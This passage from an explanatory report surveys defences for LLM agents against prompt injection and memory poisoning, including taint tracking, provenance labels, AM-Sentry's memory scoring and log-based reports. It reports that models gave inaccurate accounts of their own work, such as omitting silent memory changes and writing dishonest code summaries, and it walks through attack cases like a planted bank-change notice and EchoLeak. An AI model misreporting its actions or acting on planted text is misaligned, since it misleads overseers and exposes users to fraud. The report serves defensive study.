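$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means that a value comes from an untrusted source. Under this rule, CaMeLoT would reject the four-line program above before making any tool calls. It shows the planning model which path breaks the rule, and the model can write a new plan, perhaps one that takes the account number from the ledger. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

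*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that if a system tracks labels properly, changing untrusted data can't change any value labelled as trusted. In its example, a program takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email but keeps untrusted data out of the message's subject and text. Text planted in the email can't alter the subject or text, and the address stays labelled as untrusted. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the same work found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to track how untrusted data affects a value. If a program changes a setting only when an email contains a certain word, and the word is absent, the unchanged setting keeps its "trusted" label even though it depended on the email.

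Even a simplified split between planning and reading can help a weak model. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested reworded attacks designed to make an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B leak a secret. SecAlign, which trains models to resist injection, still let 32.5% through. Separating the planner from the model that read the web page stopped these as well, because the reading model never had the secret. In general, the reading model should receive as little information as possible, since planted text can use anything it was given to influence its answer.

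### Keeping track of where a claim came from

CaMeL's tags record provenance, which is also the natural starting point for defences against falsehood. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from when the agent saves it, so that the software can later give less weight to memories from untrusted sources or set them aside. They also want the summarising step to distinguish trusted from untrusted text.

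The record of where information came from has to be kept when that information is rewritten. In CaMeLoT, a value is only as trusted as its least trusted source, so a summary of fifty notes from the bookkeeper and one outside email counts as entirely untrusted. This label is safe but nearly useless, because almost every long summary will contain something from outside. Storing each claim separately with its own source avoids this problem but makes the memory longer and clumsier.

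The software also has to act on the label. The agents in *Manufactured Confidence* responded to a memory's wording, not its source, so adding "from an outside email" to the text may change little. A payment program that refuses numbers with that label can block them even if the label has no effect on the model.

Provenance shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. A supplier that really has changed banks will also send its notice from outside the company, so its email will carry the same label as the thief's. If the thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox, the record will correctly list the supplier as the sender of a false notice. Trusted sources can also be out of date, like the medical guidelines that models followed in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. Provenance does provide a list of claims to check, and a way to find everything that depends on a claim once it turns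 out to be false.

### Checks before and after saving

Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that checks a memory before the agent saves it and again when the agent recalls it. The first check comes in three levels of strictness. At the lowest, a language model simply decides whether the information will be useful. At the middle level, it scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on four things: how identifiable its origin is ($o$), how reliable the information is ($r$), how close it comes to being an instruction ($t$) and how useful it will be ($u$). A fixed formula then decides:

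$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o)$$

The software saves the memory if its usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and its vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6.

Consider how the thief's notice would fare. Under the scoring guide, contact information gets $t = 0.1$, an untrusted email gets $o = 0.2$, and essential information gets $u = 1$. Suppose that the model doesn't trust the notice at all and sets $r = 0$. Then

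$$U = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6, \qquad V = 0.1 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.08$$

and the software saves it. An instruction from the same sender would have $t = 1$ and $V = 0.8$, so the software would reject it. If the model took the instruction to come from a client ($o = 0.5$), $V$ would be only 0.5, and that instruction could get through as well. The middle level thus has the same blind spot as the detectors, since it looks mainly for orders.

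The strictest level would probably stop the notice. It scores each memory on seven criteria, including whether it contradicts other memories, whether anyone could verify it and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A bad score on the last of these three is enough to reject the memory. A second model then checks for signs that planted text has misled the first. But a genuine notice of new bank details could change the agent's behaviour just as much, so the assistant would probably not store it either and would send the next payment to a closed account.

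When the agent recalls memories, a further check discards any that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions from untrusted sources, make unverifiable claims from outside, or contradict trusted information. This check can catch a false account number that was missed earlier, provided the old number is still in memory to contradict it.

Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced the success of their attacks with little loss of usefulness. They measured usefulness on a simulated working week that included changed deadlines and contact details. This is the right kind of test because an overly strict check would wrongly block such changes. AM-Sentry's extra model calls add some delay and expense each time the agent saves something.

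A simpler defence is for the agent to save less, though it then remembers less. Dash and colleagues call precise rules about what an agent may store the first line of defence, and point to OpenClaw's lower rates as evidence.

### Independent sources

None of these checks can establish who owns a bank account. That requires a source the thief couldn't have written. Two emails aren't independent if one person could have sent both, and two memories aren't independent if they go back to the same email. Software can easily miss this, as it did when reworded copies of a false claim got past a rule requiring two sources.

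One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs limits how much one document can influence an agent's handling of the others. For example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files or make the agent send anything else. The design confines the falsehood to that file but doesn't detect it, so the accounts department may still receive a fake invoice.

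For payments, the strongest check is still the list of approved account numbers, with a person calling the supplier before changing an entry. This check blocks the wrongful payment even when manipulated context has misled the assistant, but it prevents false answers only if the assistant must also use the list to answer questions about account numbers. Suppliers who really have changed banks wait a day or two longer for their money.

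A company can verify claims this way because it has few suppliers and can telephone them. Most of what an assistant tells people can't be checked against a similar record, and checking every statement in a news summary would take longer than reading the news itself. Verification is therefore practical mainly for claims that lead to high-stakes actions and for facts already on record.

### Reports built from the log

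The assistant's account of its own actions is much easier to get right, because the harness logs the assistant's tool calls. The harness can write that part of the report directly from the log, without using the model. For the invoice payment, it might list the amount, the account number and the email that the number came from, and note that the company had never paid this account before. The bookkeeper could then call the bank the same day.

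Such a report doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on anyone thinking to ask. It would include MemGhost's silent changes to memory, even those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out when the user asked what it had done. Models also misdescribe their work when nobody has attacked them. Digital Applied quotes a test from Anthropic's card in which 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

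The log has to be stored where neither the agent nor planted text can alter it, and the report has to use the bank's data for what the bank did. If the report copied the payee's name from the model's tool call, the bookkeeper would still be misled into thinking that the company had paid the supplier. A log also records only what the software counts as an action. In EchoLeak, the data left when a program loaded a web address in the model's answer, so a list of the model's tool calls would have shown nothing unusual.

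The remaining problem is length. An agent that works for an hour may make hundreds of tool calls, and people will skip a list of them as readily as they click through confirmations. A short report has to be limited to the actions that matter, such as payments to new accounts, messages to outsiders and changes to memory. If the model chooses which actions to include, planted text can influence what it leaves out, so the company needs to write the selection rules in advance.
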